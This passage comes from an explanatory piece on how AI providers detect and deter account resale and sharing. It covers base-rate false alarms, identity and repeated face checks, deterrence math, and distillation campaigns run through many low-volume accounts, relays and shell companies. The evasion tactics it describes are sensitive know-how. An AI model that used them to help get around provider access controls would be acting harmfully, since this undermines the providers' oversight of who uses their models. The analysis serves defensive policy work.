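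Even a usage cap may miss a large pool of accounts if each one sends few requests. The Alibaba campaign in Reuters' report averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, and Moonshot averaged fewer than six when it forwarded customer requests. These averages are calculated as if every account was active throughout, so the real daily rates were higher if accounts were soon banned and replaced. At its peak, however, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each.

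Comparing accounts can reveal patterns that no single account shows. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts partly through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. These signals work better against an organized campaign than against two friends who share a subscription.

False alarms are a serious problem when resale is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 accounts are resold, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 accounts that were resold and 990 that were not. More than half of the people flagged will have done nothing wrong, so a ban based on this detector alone would be unfair. Anthropic can instead require an identity check when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. The check gives many honest users a way to keep their accounts. However, it excludes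 people without acceptable ID, and someone recruited to take the check in the user's place may pass.

Anthropic's published figures only partly measure how often it bans accounts by mistake. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It reversed about 11% of appealed bans, or 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the true error rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and reviewers can make mistakes too. The figures also cover every kind of violation, so they do not show how accurately Anthropic detects shared accounts.

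Detection can also intrude on privacy. Location, payment details, typing rhythm and working hours may help distinguish one user from another, but they also reveal a lot about each person. Okta reports that Anthropic developed a fingerprinting system to detect abuse in Asian time zones and planned to remove it after developing other methods. A time zone is weak evidence of abuse because millions of legitimate users share it.

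Okta, which sells passkey software, recommends instead that services require a passkey to create an account. It has not yet seen passkeys in the sign-up fraud it tracks, and argues that requiring them would make mass account creation uneconomic. This argument holds only if the service uses attestation to reject software-generated passkeys. Okta accepts that even then, a determined person could still open an account.

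### Repeated face checks

A service could ask Mara for a new selfie every month and compare it with the one from her identity check. This would seriously hinder a reseller with 20,000 accounts, who would have to keep thousands of recruited people available, but it would barely inconvenience a friend who lives with Mara and borrows her account.

The checks would also reject some honest users. At NIST's limit of 1% false rejections, and if errors were independent, the chance of at least one in twelve monthly checks would be

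1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%

If a face check wrongly rejected a legitimate user 1% of the time and errors were independent, someone checked on each of 250 working days would have about a 92% chance of being rejected at least once. Letting people try again would reduce this chance, but errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. Someone with a facial difference, or whose appearance has changed since the first check, may fail repeatedly. Blind users may also have trouble positioning the camera. A service needs another way to verify these people, and it has to keep facial data for as long as it continues the checks.

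A face check just before a consequential action is more informative than one at a fixed time each month. It can show that Mara was probably there, but not that she chose the action herself.

### Does personal responsibility deter lending?

If the records lead to Mara, she has a reason not to lend her account. In a simple model, lending is a bad bargain for her when

*g* < *p* × *L*

where *g* is what she gains, *p* is the chance that someone catches and punishes her, and *L* is what she would lose. Suppose a buyer offers Mara $2,000, she has a 10% chance of being caught, and losing her job and professional reputation would cost her $50,000. Her expected loss is $5,000, so she should refuse. Identity binding strengthens this deterrent by raising *p*.

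Holding people responsible for what others do with their credentials works best for employees and licensed professionals, who have a lot to lose and are easy to find. It is less reliable for favors between colleagues, because someone may trust a colleague too much to think about the risk. A company should tell its staff plainly that they have this responsibility, and make it easy to report a mistake.

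A ban hardly matters to a villager who takes cash for an identity check and never wanted to use Claude. Heavier penalties could be unjust, because the villager may not understand what the buyer plans to do. Qian warns that the same facial data could later help criminals open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the villager to face the legal and reputational consequences. If the identity is stolen, the named person agreed to nothing, and punishing them would not deter the thief.

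A buyer in another country can be hard to stop even after investigators identify it. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's activity to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic later attributed to Moonshot another 23 million exchanges made between May and July, and to DeepSeek over 12.1 million made in 14 days of July. Better detection may explain part of the increase over the February totals, but public exposure did not stop either company. Both are in China, where an American company has little power to enforce its terms.

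The potential gain can also exceed any realistic penalty. An AI company may save months of research by copying a competitor's model, and a criminal may expect to make millions from an attack. If the chance of punishment is 1%, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain to deter someone who weighs the gain against the expected penalty. Reducing the gain is often more practical, for example by limiting how much one account can use and requiring separate approval for the most dangerous capabilities.

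A developer could also hold an organization responsible for the people it sponsors, and suspend the whole organization if a member sells access. This would give an established employer a reason to supervise its staff, but it would not deter a company that exists only to obtain access. Anthropic reports that MiniMax ran a relay service through a shell company with no obvious links to its owner. Banning the shell company would not stop MiniMax from setting up another.
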